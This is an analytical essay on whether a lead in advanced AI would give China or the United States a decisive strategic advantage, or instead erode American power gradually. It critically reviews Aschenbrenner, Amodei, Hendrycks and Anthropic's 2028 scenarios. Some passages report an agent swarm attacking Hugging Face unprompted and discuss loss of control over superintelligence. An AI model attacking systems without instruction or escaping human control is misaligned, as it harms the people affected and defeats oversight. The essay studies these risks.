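# Would a lead in advanced AI be decisive? What a Chinese lead would mean for American power

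## What a decisive advantage and American hegemony mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 many people in Washington and Silicon Valley have described their competition as a race. They agree much less about what the winner would get. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a competent person, and no American laboratory matches it for another year. What could Beijing do, during that year or because of it, that it cannot do now, and what would Americans lose?

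Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research institute, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). One possibility he raised was a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that it "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". Another was a slower shift in the balance of power as several militaries adopt the technology at scale. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives five ways, only one of them military, in which such AI could move power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and later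 political upheaval. CNAS adds that the leading state would still have to turn its AI into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans might be as wide as the one between humans and frogs. Neither term is precise. Some writers they cite think AGI is already here, while 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved quickly toward earlier dates.

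An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds itself because AI does the work of improving AI, and each better system speeds up the next round of research. During one, a year's lead would mean a much larger gap in capability. In a hypothetical case where AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a laboratory that is one year ahead has twice the capability of its rival. If AI systems doing the research speed it up tenfold, capability doubles ten times in a year, and the one-year gap becomes a factor of about a thousand. More than half of the survey's respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technology in general would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that no AI can skip those steps.

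Debates about how fast a follower can catch up use several other terms. Compute is the chips and computing time that laboratories use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a better one, which can give a follower much of the better model's ability cheaply. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, either to rival countries or through one country's economy, and the two can happen at very different speeds.

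### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The "it" originally referred to an AI project. In *Superintelligence 7*, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter on the idea as asking whether one project could get so far ahead that it would dictate the future.

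Later writers have defined a decisive advantage both more strictly and more loosely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a more operational test of whether the holder has an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. People who want America to race tend to use looser language. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Mateusz treats this as equivalent to Bostrom's idea. That seems hasty, because a country can have robust military superiority over its rivals without being close to dominating the world.

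The term "decisive advantage" combines three things that can vary independently: how large the advantage is, how long it lasts, and whether its holder chooses to use it.

Domination requires a very large advantage. Russia can destroy American cities today but is in no position to run the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage needed also changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. To dominate a nuclear-armed country, the leader would have to deal with its second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore treat undermining nuclear retaliation as a condition of any decisive military advantage. They add that AI would not necessarily give the leader such an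 advantage if it spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

Mateusz distinguishes a decisive advantage from lesser ones, such as enough power to win a war with painful losses, or a strong negotiating position that still leaves room for compromise. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as proof that being much stronger is not enough to impose one's will. These examples are slightly weaker evidence than he suggests, because American forces overthrew the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks but failed to determine what came next. A country that only wanted to end a rival's dominance would not have to solve that problem.

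A decisive advantage is somewhat easier to believe of states than of the small projects Bostrom had in mind. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. A great power with a sixth of the world's output would need only a fivefold jump to match everyone else combined.

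How long a lead lasts is a separate question from how large it is. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A first-mover advantage ordinarily means a temporary head start, which may fade or grow. The argument for racing requires more than that. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage, and those two properties need separate arguments. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggested a possible link between them. A leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up, which could turn a short lead into a permanent order.

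Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use this brief monopoly to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's discussion of the episode, lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell (at times) and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Washington instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which a United Nations agency would have controlled the technology. Stalin refused because he expected the Western side to outvote him, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The American advantage may never have been decisive. One reader of Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had survived far worse losses in 1941 and 1942 than a few bombs could have inflicted. Such restraint is also hard to promise in advance. Patell and Guest note that a government's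 intentions can change once overwhelming power is within reach, and a rival has to plan for that.

### Hegemony

Hegemony is the position of a state that is stronger than any other and does the most to set the rules others follow. American hegemony consists of military reach, economic weight, the dollar, alliances and influence over international rules. The United States can fight far from home because it has bases and carrier fleets across three continents. China's navy has more ships, but China has few bases abroad. The two economies are close in size, with the American one larger at market exchange rates and the Chinese one larger after adjusting for prices. Banks everywhere need access to dollar payments, and Washington can cut them off. The United States has defence treaties with most of Europe and with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, while China has one such treaty,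 with North Korea. Washington can also block major decisions at the International Monetary Fund, and its export rules bind foreign chip factories that use American technology.

The United States has been the hegemon for decades without anything like a decisive strategic advantage. It could not even stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. So China could displace America as hegemon and still be unable to dictate terms to it. American hegemony could also end without another country taking its place.

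Some of these components also depend on technology much more directly than others. An AI breakthrough might change a military balance in a few years, while treaties and patterns of currency use have outlasted several technological revolutions. OpenAI argues in a paper on AI and international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The company has an interest in this reading of history because it sells a general-purpose technology, but the reading is not unusual. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

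### What Americans could lose

In September 2026, Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). It is unclear from the slogan what the loser would lose, and people discussing a Chinese lead often conflate at least four different things.

American primacy, the position of being the leading power, is most directly at stake. A country can lose primacy and remain independent and democratic. Britain had the world's leading navy and currency in 1900 and had lost both positions by the 1950s, but nobody conquered it and its people continued to vote governments out of office. The comparison is optimistic, because the power that replaced Britain was a friendly democracy.

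American security means safety from attack and coercion. Americans became much less secure when the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them, even though the United States remained richer and stronger. A Chinese lead in cyberattack could similarly reduce American security even if the United States stayed ahead in most other respects.

Freedoms inside the United States could suffer from an American victory as well as from foreign pressure, so winning the race does not guarantee the freedoms many people want to protect by winning it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and Mateusz fears that a race would concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers.

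The fourth loss is freedom in other countries. People in Taiwan, or in countries that run on Chinese digital infrastructure, might feel it long before Americans do. This is why CNAS urges Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital systems. An American could reasonably care about all four losses, but evidence that one would happen doesn't show that the others would.

### From Bostrom's book to Washington

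Bostrom's term took about a decade to move from philosophy to policy. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account that stresses industry's part in spreading the race narrative, describes what happened next. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

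ChatGPT appeared a month later. According to Transformer, "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington policy circles only after that, together with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the combined argument in June 2024. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

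The Trump administration still treats AI as a race but has changed what counts as winning. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", which the plan seeks largely through the wide adoption of American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. His definition concerns hegemony, and the United States could meet it even if no country ever gained a decisive strategic advantage.

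### Three positions

Some people think the first country to build very advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others, including nuclear powers. Others expect that a Chinese lead would erode American power and freedoms over years, through many channels and without a single defeat. A third group thinks a Chinese lead would not be the main danger, because any lead would be too brief or too hard to convert into power.

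Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the first of these views the dominance doctrine, and they identify an assumption in it that is easy to miss: the country that builds superintelligence can control it. If that is false, the flag on the laboratory matters much less. Where control holds, the three positions part on these points:

- how long leads in AI last, given espionage, distillation and open-weight models
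- whether a lead compounds, in AI research or in the wider economy
- whether any lead could defeat a rival with a second-strike capability
- how technical superiority turns into influence over other countries, and how quickly
- what Beijing would want to do with a lead
- what the side that falls behind can do about it

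## The case for a sudden and decisive advantage

A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it in other areas. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks no country could make up for falling behind in superintelligence, because the leader would use it to invent every other kind of weapon faster. He argued this in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Two years later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that the process Aschenbrenner described had begun. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

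1. AI systems take over the work of AI research. Amodei writes that this is "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic.
2. Progress in AI accelerates. According to Amodei, AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.
3. A lead of months becomes a large gap in ability. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from "substantially superhuman" ones.
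4. The leader turns that ability into weapons and cyber tools, including "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force".
5. The leader disarms or coerces its rival before the rival can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks it could even "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent".
6. The leader keeps its position, and countries that were only months behind find themselves "permanently left behind".

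Automated research, faster progress and a widening gap are forecasts about technology, though the gap will widen only if companies guard their models well enough to keep the follower from stealing them. New weapons are also a technological forecast, but somebody has to pay for them, build them and train soldiers to use them. Disarming a rival is partly political. Engineers can work out whether a sensor will find a submarine, but a head of government has to decide whether to risk losing several cities if the engineers are wrong. Keeping the advantage afterwards is almost wholly political, since the winner would have to spend decades stopping other countries from building superintelligence.

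The argument works only if every step holds. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 26%. Nobody has good grounds for the 80% figure, and the later steps may be more likely than that once the earlier ones hold, because very capable AI would help with each of the later steps. But the calculation shows how someone can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even a one-in-four chance of ending up at another country's mercy would justify great effort to avoid it.

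### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. They would get through a century of military invention in less than a decade. Over the twentieth century, armies went from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would be worth in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. Attackers normally want to outnumber dug-in defenders by between three and five to one, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided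 munitions, sensors, tank sights and similar equipment, none of it "godlike".

If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary military technology, and a lead of two or three years reproduces the gap between the coalition and Iraq. A six-month lead equals only five years, a gap armies often tolerate, so Aschenbrenner needs a separate argument for his claim that "mere months could be decisive". He suggests that in a rapid intelligence explosion the first superhuman systems might be enough on their own, before their owner had put them to wide use. They could shut down an older military by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with small drone swarms, or design a disease for which only the attacker had a cure. These methods are quicker than re-equipping an army, but they are more speculative, and someone still has to manufacture the drones and pathogens.

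The Gulf War is weaker evidence for his view than its lopsided casualties make it seem. The coalition spent about five months bringing its forces to the region and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and Iraq could do little to interfere. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain such uneven losses, because it had let the coalition exploit mistakes that a more skilful army would not have made. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another twelve years. Most importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

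Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, or the leader might find a way to switch off the weapons remotely. His only evidence from real wars concerns missile defence. He says Israel and its partners intercepted 99% of a salvo of 300 Iranian missiles, but that rate would not be good enough against nuclear warheads, because three out of 300 would get through. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. Whether nuclear forces could survive such an attack is disputed.

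The tools he describes also work at different speeds. Hacking might take effect within weeks, but building thousands of interceptors for every missile would require the industrial boom he also predicts, in which the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year and leaves its rivals' far behind "within at most a decade". That would give a rival time to respond. The argument that a lead of months would be decisive therefore rests mainly on cyberattack, small numbers of drones and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Methodically overcoming a nuclear arsenal would probably take a lead of years.

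Aschenbrenner's account of how the winner would keep power is most convincing about rule at home. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. Robots that obey one man would remove that check, and AI systems could assess every citizen for disloyalty. Abroad, he imagines a bargain once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. He thinks this would take a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, since in a close race each side would be too tempted to break any treaty. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds him more reliable on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which is a reason to trust the later, political part of his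 argument less than the earlier, technical part.

### The "strategic monopoly"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a country to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power in much the way Aschenbrenner describes. A laboratory would copy an automated AI researcher thousands of times, setting off an intelligence explosion. The resulting weapons might include a missile defence good enough to block a rival's second strike.

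Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang differ from Aschenbrenner over what a rival would do while the United States built up its lead. He wants the United States to build that lead and then offer terms. They think a government that saw a monopoly coming would sabotage the leading project rather than wait for the offer, and they expect the threat of sabotage to hold both sides back. So they oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence first, while Aschenbrenner expects and favours a government-led project.

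Aschenbrenner himself states much of their premise in a footnote, where he says countries will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the enemy gets too far ahead. He takes this as one more reason why a close race would be dangerous and a long lead valuable, but a frightened rival would try to prevent a long lead. Both works agree that superintelligence could produce overwhelming weapons. However, the leader wins only if the rival fails to respond, and the rival's best chance comes before the weapons exist, when it needs only to damage data centres and power lines. Aschenbrenner says little about how the United States would get through that period.

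### What Amodei fears from a Chinese lead

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that he expects to speed up science enormously. He argues that such AI would not transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments and hardware take time. He still wants democracies to gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, and to use it for military superiority while offering AI's benefits to countries that join them. If this works, he thinks democracies might be able to make their lead last, which he calls an "eternal 1991".

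A few months later, in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei asked what a country could do with ten million more people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. He expected faster economic growth and scientific progress, better intelligence analysis, and control of drone swarms. A country with those advantages might defeat its rivals suddenly or outgrow them over twenty years.

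Amodei's main worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is loss of control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and he fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He therefore wants companies to slow down, but only as much as American laboratories can without losing their lead over Chinese ones. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

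He gives two reasons for this. Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks (that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". If they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". His warning about a Chinese lead therefore rests on loss of control or military domination, though his remarks on growth and science also allow for gradual erosion. The claim that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which he treats as a failure of the whole industry.

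Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, replied the next day in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need their own drones and cyber defences, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in different areas, such as benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics and factory automation. A Chinese model might top a leaderboard in October and lose its place in November. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. He adds that people have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units before AI-driven drones can fight.

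This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who goes from a better model to military domination in one sentence and does not explain there how drones would overcome a nuclear deterrent. It is a weaker criticism of Aschenbrenner, who describes the steps in between, though mostly as things that could happen. The point about factories may even support Amodei's argument. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and leads in much of the manufacturing and mineral processing that Bauschard lists, so it is better placed than the United States to turn a lead in models into large numbers of weapons. The United States is ahead in computing infrastructure, and Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

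Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The accusation is not quite right, because Amodei first raises the alignment risks of Chinese projects and considers domination only for the case where the projects avoid those risks.

Amodei's conduct since then suggests that he does not think every month is decisive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his November essay, in which he insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But when he published it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Aschenbrenner had recommended using part of a lead this way, but he had in mind one of about two years. A recent estimate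 puts Chinese laboratories only six or seven months behind.

### The claim in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the claim more starkly than Amodei did. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told a Breitbart News event on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and indicated that America's large defence budget would not protect the country. In June, he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

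Later that month Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks expressed concern about China eroding America's lead. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, described them as fearing that China might pull ahead "even a little". Fearing a small lead means assuming that it would grow into a large gap in ability or that a lead of months would be decisive.

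Bessent's remarks in September also had a domestic purpose. The Straits Times thought they were aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. President Trump similarly called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. The officials may still be right, but Bessent did not explain how a Chinese lead would make the defence budget useless, so his statement is better evidence of how far the idea has spread than of whether it is true.

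The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* goes further. It predicts that Chinese dominance in AI would end American sovereignty as well as American dominance, and that Americans would not get either back "in our lifetimes". However, a country can lose its dominance without losing its sovereignty, as Britain did.

Beijing has answered with similar suspicions. The Chinese foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", and a senior Chinese security official, without naming the United States, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

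### If China were the leader

Aschenbrenner and Amodei write mainly about how the United States could keep a decisive lead. If China led instead, some steps of the argument would become harder and others easier.

China would first have to overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and says the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American laboratories closely. Followers can distil the leaders' models and copy methods already shown to work, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. A Chinese laboratory that took the lead would lose this advantage, and its American rivals might gain it.

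Aschenbrenner argues that China could take the lead by stealing an automated AI researcher from an American laboratory, starting its own intelligence explosion and running it with less caution. The theft would quickly bring China level, but the American laboratory would still have its own copy. If the laboratory also had five times the computing power, it could run five times as many automated researchers. To pull ahead, China would have to gain more from haste, or from an American pause, than it lost by having fewer chips. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could also close the chip gap, because its factories could already make adequate chips and it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

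For a Chinese lead to be decisive, American laboratories would also have to fail to catch up during the months that mattered. The United States could in principle use spies and distillation to catch up, just as China can, unless Chinese laboratories guard their models much better than American ones do.

The argument is strongest for China on building weapons, because of its manufacturing, and weakest on disarming the other side. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China and keeps many of them on submarines, so disarming it would be harder for China than disarming China would be for the United States. China might not try, and could instead use its lead to take Taiwan or push American forces out of the western Pacific. Either would greatly damage American hegemony without giving Beijing control over the United States.

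Beijing would also have to control its own AI. In Aschenbrenner's account, haste could put China ahead, but Amodei expects that same haste to produce alignment failures. The more China relies on recklessness to win, the less likely its government is to control the AI afterwards.

Finally, the United States would have to accept defeat. Suppose Beijing made the offer Aschenbrenner wants Washington to make, promising to share the benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in American affairs if the United States gave up building its own. An American president would be very unlikely to agree while the United States could still sabotage the Chinese data centres. If Washington would refuse, Aschenbrenner has to explain why Beijing would accept the same terms from Washington.

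## The case for gradual erosion

An American president could refuse a Chinese ultimatum. If the gradual erosion view is right, Beijing would never need to send one. China would grow faster, sell its AI to more countries and field better weapons, and after fifteen or twenty years Americans might notice that other governments consulted Beijing before Washington. Four premises lead to that conclusion:

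1. Nuclear weapons still deter an outright attack on the United States.
2. A lead in AI turns into power only through growth, trade, information and military weight, all of which take years.
3. A leading China would gain more from pressure short of war than from war.
4. The resulting losses add up and are hard to reverse.
5. So Americans would lose influence and room to choose without any moment of defeat.

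Something like this happened to Britain. Its economy had been shrinking relative to America's for more than half a century when, in 1956, it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to take back the Suez Canal. The pound came under pressure, and the United States blocked the international loan Britain needed until it agreed to withdraw. The crisis showed how little freedom of action Britain had left.

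### Who holds the premises

People who hold one of these premises often don't hold the others, and some would reject the conclusion. A Daily Caller article (2025), carried on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, comes close to stating the conclusion outright. It predicts that on current trends China will "control the AI universe" as the United States has controlled the internet, creating "de facto international dependence on China". In this account, which involves no military conflict, Chinese companies would lead the world economy. Beijing would have access to data from everywhere, and could influence how social media feeds rank information and how surveillance systems identify risks.

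The article's comparison with the internet is less frightening than it is meant to be. American dominance of the internet made American companies very rich and gave American spies unusual access, and European governments have spent years trying to depend less on American technology. But Europeans kept their elections, their courts and most of their wealth, and China built its own platforms. If Chinese AI did to Americans what American platforms did to Europeans, Americans would suffer a real loss but be far from subjugated. However, Beijing seems likely to direct its companies more closely than Washington directed Google and Facebook, and if it did, the comparison would understate the danger.

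The political scientist James Fearon defends the premise about nuclear weapons in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal, or a perfect defence against one. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a much larger economy and much better conventional forces could not safely invade a country with such an arsenal. Fearon does not predict erosion, however. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

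The premise that an AI lead turns into power slowly has more supporters. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because it would have to do particular valuable tasks cheaply enough to beat the alternatives. In *The Washington Quarterly*, Williams (2025) describes a competition "spanning decades" in which AI becomes a normal technology like electricity, though he still thinks it could upset the balance of power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models how AI becomes an instrument of national power, and there too the effect builds up over successive generations of AI. In the model, countries without their own AI end up at a disadvantage and have to accept the risks of relying on foreign suppliers. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how fast this happens.

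How slowly a lead in AI would shift power also depends on how capable AI becomes. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if bigger models keep improving at the same rate. He thinks this would transform the entire strategic landscape, but he doesn't assume it will happen. The erosion argument fits a world of useful, widespread AI much better than one in which superintelligence arrives that soon.

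The premise that China would prefer pressure to war has the weakest support. The closest thing to a defence of it is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which argues that the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, "without acting aggressively towards other countries". Forethought tentatively concludes that either the United States or China could probably do this, though only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. This shows that Beijing might have an alternative to war, but not that it would choose that alternative.

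CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) argues that countries are beginning to rely less on American technology companies and that China is poised to take advantage. The paper, published during a trade war, partly blames American policy. Tariffs can push a customer toward a Chinese supplier whether or not that supplier has the best model.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming economies to exist by 2028, and its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes two versions of that year.

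In the good scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When American laboratories make a leap like Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts new partners to America, which enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules for it. Talented researchers also keep moving to where the best models are, which extends the lead.

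In the bad version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Beijing has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts toward China. Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, to run cheap models that are "good enough". China can spare the chips for these centres because its own companies use American chips, which they buy under licence, smuggle in or rent in overseas data centres. Beijing gains influence over the countries whose economies run on this equipment.

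In this second scenario, American power erodes without anyone defeating the United States, and daily life there might look much the same. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, so it also objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

Although the paper's introduction warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", its full scenario keeps American models slightly ahead throughout. If a China that is slightly behind can shift the balance of power, a China that is ahead could presumably shift it further. But the scenario also implies that having the best models would not be enough to protect American power. Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It calls intelligence the most important, yet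 in its bad scenario China gains ground mainly through adoption and distribution.

Anthropic doesn't fully accept that power follows slowly from a lead in AI, either. It thinks a government could deploy a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". That may be true of hacking software, but the delays Bauschard describes would still apply to drone swarms.

Huawei may also be unable to make enough chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On those figures, it is hard to see how Huawei could equip much of the developing world by 2028, even if it exported everything it made. Small, cheap models need less computing power, so the scenario might come true for some countries and some uses. Anthropic itself claims only a "non-trivial and rapidly growing segment" of the world economy.

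Anthropic would profit from almost everything it recommends. Tighter US chip controls would leave its Chinese competitors with less computing power, US action against distillation would make it harder for them to copy its models, and US promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. The company had asked for chip controls before. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who worked in the Biden White House and later joined Anthropic, testified for the company before a Senate committee (Chhabra 2025). He said that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and he criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

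Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. According to Chhabra, the company has refused since September 2025 to serve firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China, which presumably costs it some revenue. Chip companies have the opposite interest, since looser controls would let them sell more to China. Anthropic's interest is easier to see in its choice of scenarios. In one, Washington follows the company's advice and pulls ahead, and in the other it ignores the advice and loses ground. The paper has no scenario in which Washington tightens every control and China still puts AI to use faster, and it gives no probabilities for the two it describes.

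### How fast a growth gap adds up

Suppose a lead in AI makes China's economy grow faster than America's, and that the two start out equal in size, as they roughly are today. Economists often measure gaps in growth in log points because they add up from year to year. A gap of 3 log points is about three percentage points, so if America grew by 2% a year, China would grow by about 5%. With a gap of 10 log points, China would grow by almost 13%.

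If the gap is *g* per year, the ratio of the two economies after *t* years is e^(*gt*), and it doubles every ln 2 / *g* years. A gap of 3 log points doubles the ratio in about 23 years (0.693 / 0.03), and a gap of 10 doubles it in about 7.

| Years from now | China's economy relative to America's, gap of 3 log points | The same, gap of 10 log points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 14 | 1.5 times | 4 times |
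| 23 | 2 times | 10 times |

A gap of this size has occurred before. Between 1980 and 2010 China's economy grew about 7 log points a year faster than America's, so the ratio of its output to America's rose roughly eightfold, and the United States was still the hegemon in 2010. But China began that period very poor and could copy richer countries' technology. It would now start level with the United States, and a country at the frontier has fewer technologies to copy.

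With a growth gap of 3 percentage points, China's economy would take almost six presidential terms to reach twice the size of America's. In that time, Americans could change their policies, see whether the changes worked and try again. Even with an economy half the size of China's, the United States could still be a great power. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than half the size of America's, and the Soviet Union competed with the United States for four decades, though the effort helped to ruin it.

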